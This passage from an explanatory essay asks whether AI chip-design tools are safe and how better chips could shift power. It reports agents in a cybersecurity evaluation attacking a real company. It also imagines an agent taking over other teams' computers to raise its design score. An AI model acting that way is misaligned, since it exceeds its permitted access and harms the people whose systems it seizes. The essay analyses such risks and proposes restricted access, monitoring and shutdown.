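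A numerical score doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a scored cybersecurity evaluation had attacked a real company, Hugging Face. Chip design is a very different task and may give an agent less reason to act outside it.

### Three different risks

Someone who asks whether chip design is safe for AI may be worried about any of three things:

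| Risk | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong trade-off | A program saves power that the owner would rather have spent on speed | Asking users, or offering several undominated designs |
| An omitted requirement | A program removes check bits because nobody mentioned reliability | Fixed limits, wider tests and expert review |
| Action outside the task | An agent uses computers that its owner never allowed it to use | Restricted access, monitoring and a reliable way to stop it |

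Chip metrics involve value judgments about what to measure and how to trade one measure against another. The people who make these judgments may leave out a measure that matters to the owner, or choose an exponent that sets a trade-off she wouldn't want.

A metric free of value judgments would not stop an agent from acting outside its task. Even if everybody accepted the metric and it covered everything anyone wants from a chip, an agent with access to a company's network could improve its score by taking over other teams' computers to try more designs. The chip might be excellent, but the other teams would lose their computers.

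In a sense this is just another omitted requirement, since a complete objective would forbid taking the computers. But that objective would have to cover everything the agent might do on the network, most of which has nothing to do with power, performance or area. It would be hard to write down, and chip design looked special because its goals were easy to specify. Restricting the agent's access is simpler and works equally well whether or not the metric contains value judgments.

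A program that can only place macros is fairly safe because it can do so little and because engineers check its layouts, not because its goals are numerical. A general agent with the same goals and access to a company's network could do much more than place macros, even if engineers still checked its layouts.

### Who gains from better chips

A design program could avoid all these risks and still shift power from some people to others. Suppose it produces a chip that uses 30 percent less energy per calculation. A phone with this chip will run longer on a charge. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can do about 43 percent more calculations, and its owner may use them to train a larger AI model.

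Aguirre fears that very powerful AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments. He wants governments to cap how much computation anyone may use to train or run AI, and thinks they could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Under such a cap, a data centre already at its limit could use a more efficient chip to save electricity but not to train a larger model. Without a cap, a chip design program that is safe in itself could still speed up the development of the systems Aguirre considers most dangerous.

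Better design tools could also spread control over chip design more widely. Youngman and colleagues point out that expert chip designers are scarce and concentrated, and they hope that language models will make hardware design more accessible. A university or a small company might then design a chip it couldn't afford before. But large companies already have the design data and the money for manufacturing, so they will probably benefit first.

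Arbital's entry on limited AI describes a related problem with an AI that can only output mathematical proofs. Such a system might be safe, but building it wouldn't stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. The same is true of a safe AI that designs chips, which would also make computing cheaper for whoever builds the dangerous system.
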